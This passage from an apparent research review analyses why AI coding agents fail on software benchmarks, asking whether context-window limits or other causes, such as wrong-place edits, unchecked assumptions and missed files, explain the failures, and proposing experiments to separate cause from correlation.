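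In the 97 runs where an agent spoiled its own nearly correct fix, the good edit came a median of six steps before the one that spoiled it. A fix made six steps ago is still close to the end of the context, so the agent probably hadn't lost track of it. In five of these runs the agent had written the reference fix exactly, and all five versions passed the benchmark's tests when the researchers submitted them.

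Some failures are not caused by limits on how much the agent can read. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) studied 9,374 runs by 19 agents on SWE-bench Verified and found 12 tasks that no agent solved, even though the reference fix changes at most ten lines in one file. The best agent opened the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10. In 10 of the 12, it made its change in the wrong part of the program's design.

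One of these bugs is in matplotlib. On high-resolution screens, the library doubles a figure's resolution internally, and each time a user saves and reloads the figure, the resolution doubles again. The reference fix takes three lines and restores the original value before saving. The agent found the right file and identified the doubling, but tried to prevent it by editing four files of display code. It isn't clear that a larger context window would have helped.

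*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li et al., 2026) looked for the decisive error in each of 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people checked every run. The median failed run had 27 steps, and the decisive error came at step 7. The agent in the first section's example would have about 25,000 tokens in its context by then. The most common cause was an unchecked assumption (30.7%), followed by missing knowledge (24.0%).

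Another 14.9% of the decisive errors came from ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement. Some of those may be context problems, since an instruction at the start of a run gets further away with every turn. The study does not show how often the window filled up, because it left out 1,197 runs that ended abnormally or never finished. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of these to the infrastructure and the harness, but any run that crashed because the context overflowed would be among the excluded runs. The models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2025.

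### Larger codebases

On very large projects, agents more often miss code they need. *LoLBench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks from 29 software systems, including Kubernetes and the Java platform OpenJDK, which average 2.4 million lines of code. Each task starts from a written proposal for a new feature, and the real change averages about 5,500 lines in 65 files. The best of 28 combinations of model and harness solved 14% of the tasks.

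Researchers used fixed rules and a language model to divide the blame for each failure among the stages of the work. Finding the code received about a third of the blame, and editing it received 27%. Nearly all of that third came from runs in which the agent changed some of the right files and missed others.

Peng and colleagues call this missing cross-module context, but the agents had plenty of room left in their windows. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex sent 17.5 million input tokens per task over 135 turns, or about 129,000 per turn, an eighth of its window. Agents also failed to change some files they had opened. Depending on the agent, they looked at 46–86% of the existing files that needed changes and edited 37–65%.

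To test how much this matters, the researchers gave three of the agents a list of the files in the real solution and a description of its programming interface. Claude Code with Opus 5 went from solving 14% of tasks to 34%, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol from 3% to 25%, and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Flash from 1% to 17%. This is stronger evidence than a label because the agents and tasks stayed the same and only the information they received changed.

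The gain probably overstates the value of knowing where to look, because the description also tells the agent which names to use. When Deng and colleagues removed the written requirements and interface from SWE-bench Pro's tasks, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, which they attribute to tests that reject valid solutions with different names. LoLBench's tests use only public interfaces, which should reduce the problem but not remove it. Even with the extra help, the best agent failed two-thirds of the tasks.

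Sourcegraph's *Why coding agents fail in large codebases* draws on 1,281 scored runs in more than 40 large open-source projects. Sourcegraph sells code search, and its comparison is between agents with and without search tools of that kind. It lists five patterns:

- The agent explores until its time runs out.
- It picks the wrong one of several files or functions with similar names.
- It changes only some of the affected files.
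- It keeps searching and reversing its approach.
- It reads so much irrelevant code that it loses focus.

Of the five failure patterns Sourcegraph lists, only the last concerns the context itself. Sourcegraph calls it context overflow but describes distraction rather than a full window. It says endless exploration is the most common pattern but gives no share for any of the five, so its list doesn't show how many failures are due to context.

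In the company's figures by project size, search tools lowered the average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) by 0.08 on projects under 400,000 lines and raised it by 0.26 on projects of 400,000 to 2 million lines. Grep was usually enough for a project of 200,000 lines, although at ten tokens per line such a project is twice the size of a million-token window. The size at which agents begin to struggle therefore seems to depend on how hard the project is to search, and a somewhat larger window would not raise it much.

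### A bare harness on short runs

In November 2026, Park and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 40 from SWE-bench Pro and 20 from Terminal-Bench 2. Their bare harness, which gives the agent little more than a shell, was about as accurate as Claude Code and Codex, and more accurate with some models. Claude Code and Codex often cost twice as much. If context management decided many outcomes, these more elaborate harnesses should have solved more tasks than the bare one.

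Earlier data show the same trend. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared agents that ran the same model in different harnesses. The gap in solved tasks was 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that stronger models need less guidance.

The result is weak evidence about long sessions, because these benchmark runs were much shorter than the everyday sessions described in the first section. In runs that short, a harness rarely has to shorten the history, so doing it well brings little advantage. The test also has only 100 tasks, so it could miss a difference of several points.

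LoLBench tested Claude Code and the minimal Mini SWE Agent on longer runs, both with Opus 5. Each solved 14 of the 100 tasks, but Claude Code sent fewer input tokens per turn (about 107,000 against 193,000), cost less per task ($15.30 against $43.60) and passed more of the tests for the new features (52.7% against 44.7%). This fits the idea that a harness matters more when runs are long, but the harnesses differ in many ways besides how they handle context, and 14 solved tasks each is a small basis for comparison.

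### Telling cause from correlation

Failed runs tend to be longer, but this doesn't necessarily mean that a full context causes failure. Majgaonkar and colleagues found that failed runs had 13–83% more steps than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that failed runs were longer for each of their 19 agents, but when they compared different agents on the same task, those that solved it took more steps on average (44.0) than those that failed (39.6). Task difficulty probably explains the reversal, since hard tasks both take longer and fail more often.

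The comparison within tasks is also biased, because stronger agents may take more steps, for instance to test their work. It doesn't show how the same agent would do on the same task with a shorter history.

Failure can also make a run longer. Zhao and colleagues found that only 18% of failing agents stopped soon after the point from which they never recovered. About a quarter kept fixing the wrong problem for a median of 21 more steps.

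Overflow is easy to count because it leaves a record, such as a provider error or a compaction by the harness. A failure caused by a fact buried in a long context leaves no such record. Suppose an agent working on the online shop reads at turn 8 that `quantize_amount` expects cents, and at turn 70, after about 60 more turns of tool output, writes a call that passes euros. A judge that reads the last 20 turns would label the run a wrong solution, and the method in *Coherence Collapse* would count it as a failure of edit quality if the agent had edited the right function. Both labels would be accurate, but the length of the context could still be the cause. An agent that had misunderstood the function from the start would leave much the same record.

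Counts of overflow therefore miss some of the harm that long contexts do, and researchers can find the rest only by changing something and rerunning the agent. Ledger allows one such test because it reminds the agent of its earlier work without shortening the history. In Mini SWE Agent, it cut the number of unsolved tasks by 18.3% with GPT-5 mini and 21.5% with MiniMax M2.5. As a loose estimate, perhaps as many as a fifth of the original failures involved an agent losing track of its own run, though part of the gain may have another source.

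The cleanest way to test whether the context window causes failures is to vary only its size, keeping the model, harness, tasks and compaction rules the same and running each task several times. If the agent solves more tasks with the larger window, the smaller window caused the extra failures, however a judge would label them. Fan and colleagues' harness study came close to this design, and far more of its unmanaged runs overflowed the smallest window than the largest.

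Such a test measures only the net effect. A larger window keeps the agent from losing text, but it also lets old output pile up, which can lower accuracy well before the window is full. If these effects cancel out, the scores will match. To test whether burying the fact contributed to the failure in the shop example, a researcher could restart the run from turn 69 many times, removing the irrelevant output since turn 8 in half of the runs. If the agent passed cents more often in the shortened runs, the extra text was at least part of the cause.
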